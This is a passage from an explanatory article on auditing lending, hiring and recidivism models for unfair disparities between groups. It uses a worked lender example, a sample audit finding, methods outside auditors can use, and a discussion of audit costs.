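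Hays and colleagues retrained models on three public datasets covering income, employment and mortgages. After about 60 models, each additional model improved the result by only hundredths of a per cent. Following the rule generally meant training tens more models than necessary. Lenders have much more data, so their models may vary less and cost more to train. The rule also covers only the search the lender chose to make, so a lender could satisfy it by searching thoroughly among models that are all similarly unfair.

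The smallest of 140 gaps is partly due to luck, so the auditor kept half of the respondents for a final test. On that half, the chosen model approves 240 of 400 Black applicants (60 per cent) and 852 of 1,200 white applicants (71 per cent). The gap is 11 points, compared with 9 when the model was chosen, and the impact ratio is 0.85, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.92. On the earlier loans, AUC is 0.777, a loss of 0.003. Nobody knows whether the applicants whom only the new model accepts would repay, so Alder agrees to lend to 300 of them as a trial.

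### Notices, report and repetition (steps 8 to 10)

The auditor randomly selects 300 refusal notices for consolidation loans and recalculates the reasons using the reference point Alder chose in advance. In 27 notices (9 per cent), finance-company loans had counted against the applicant, but the notice gave "insufficient credit references" instead. One wrong entry in Alder's table of phrases caused all 27 errors. Alder corrects the table and reissues every notice that used the entry.

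Damen and colleagues suggest that the audit report follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work in which auditors give "limited" or "reasonable" assurance depending on how much they tested. The assurance should cover only the steps the auditor performed. Black and colleagues describe internal memos that list a model's inputs, performance, test results and rejected alternatives, but also found that some lenders focus on justifying disparities to regulators rather than reducing them. A useful report therefore includes failed and abandoned tests. It also names whoever rejects a fairer model, since the interviewees said that executives can reject one and accept the legal risk.

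Alder will repeat steps 3, 4 and 8 three months after introducing a new model, and the whole audit every year. The auditor's finding reads:

> From August to October 2026, Alder approved 54 per cent of Black and 72 per cent of white survey respondents who applied for consolidation loans. The impact ratio was 0.75 (95 per cent interval 0.70 to 0.80). For small loans it was 0.98 (0.94 to 1.01). Sixty per cent of applicants did not answer the survey, so the ratios for all applicants may differ. The number of finance-company loans accounted for 5 to 7 points of the 18-point gap, depending on the method. We found no clear evidence that this input improves predictions of repayment. Credit utilisation, which does improve those predictions, accounted for 2 to 5 points. Our methods gave conflicting results for length of credit history. Another model reduced the gap to 11 points among applicants we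 had not used in the search for alternatives. It lowered AUC from 0.780 to 0.777, within the limit that Alder had accepted beforehand. We did not show that the additional people it approves would repay, or that no fairer model exists. Alder's model does not use race. We found no evidence that Alder chose any input to disadvantage a group, but we cannot rule it out. Whether the gap violates Massachusetts law depends on how much loss of accuracy a court would require Alder to accept. A software error caused 60 wrongful refusals of small loans, and 27 of 300 notices for consolidation loans gave a wrong reason. Alder has corrected both faults.

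### Hiring tools, recidivism scores and outside auditors

For a hiring tool, the auditor takes measurements separately for each job at each employer and counts who actually got an interview. Step 6 requires evidence that the tool predicts good work. This is hard to get because employers see only the work of people they hired, and managers' ratings may be biased too. The employer should choose between models before any applicant depends on the results. If a language model reads the résumés, the auditor submits matched pairs of résumés with the prompt the employer uses. US law mostly leaves step 8 to the employer, except where the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies.

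For a recidivism score, the auditor also needs error rates and a test for differential prediction, like the one in PATTERN's reviews. Tang and colleagues' analysis of the COMPAS data flagged Black men under 25, who received more predictions of reoffending than average, and white women, who received fewer, but it does not show whether those predictions were right. Where possible, the auditor should repeat step 6 with convictions instead of arrests. The alternatives in step 7 include moving the threshold or dropping the score. In step 8, the defendant should receive enough detail to recalculate the score.

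An auditor who can only query a system can still test whether a characteristic affects the score. But the auditor needs the specification to check the software against its design, later outcomes to test the justification, and the training data to retrain the model.

Cen and colleagues offer outsiders a partial substitute for step 7. The company hands over some test data, a small sample of its training data, the size of its model and the amount of data it used for training. The outsider trains as few as seven small models, each with a different penalty for a gap between groups, and plots each model's error against its gap. The outsider then fits a curve to the best results to predict how small a gap a model as large as the company's could reach without more error. If the curve predicted 12 points for Alder instead of 18, a rejected applicant would have grounds to ask a court for fuller access.

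Cen and colleagues consider the estimate conservative because better models than the outsider's probably exist. But they tested it only on artificial data, where they found that several curves could fit the same results. These curves may give different predictions for a large model. They also acknowledge that a court might not accept a prediction in place of a working alternative.

### What an audit costs

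Computing can be very cheap. Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models in about 138 days of processor time, which they estimate would cost about 165 dollars to rent. Those were simple models on small samples, and the figure excludes staff, legal advice and surveys. Even at 20 dollars a model, training Alder's 140 candidates would cost 2,800 dollars, plus the cost of training the models that failed the accuracy limit.

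An organisation with little money can start with steps 3, 4 and 8, which need no new models. At Alder, those steps were enough to find the software error, the gap and the wrong notices. The lenders in Black and colleagues' study similarly reserve their most thorough tests for the models that affect customers most directly.

Whether companies will pay also depends on outside pressure. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that the lender would not review its models at all without the legal risk. Interviewees worried more about regulators' examinations than private lawsuits. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so some of the interviewees' employers may have cut back since.
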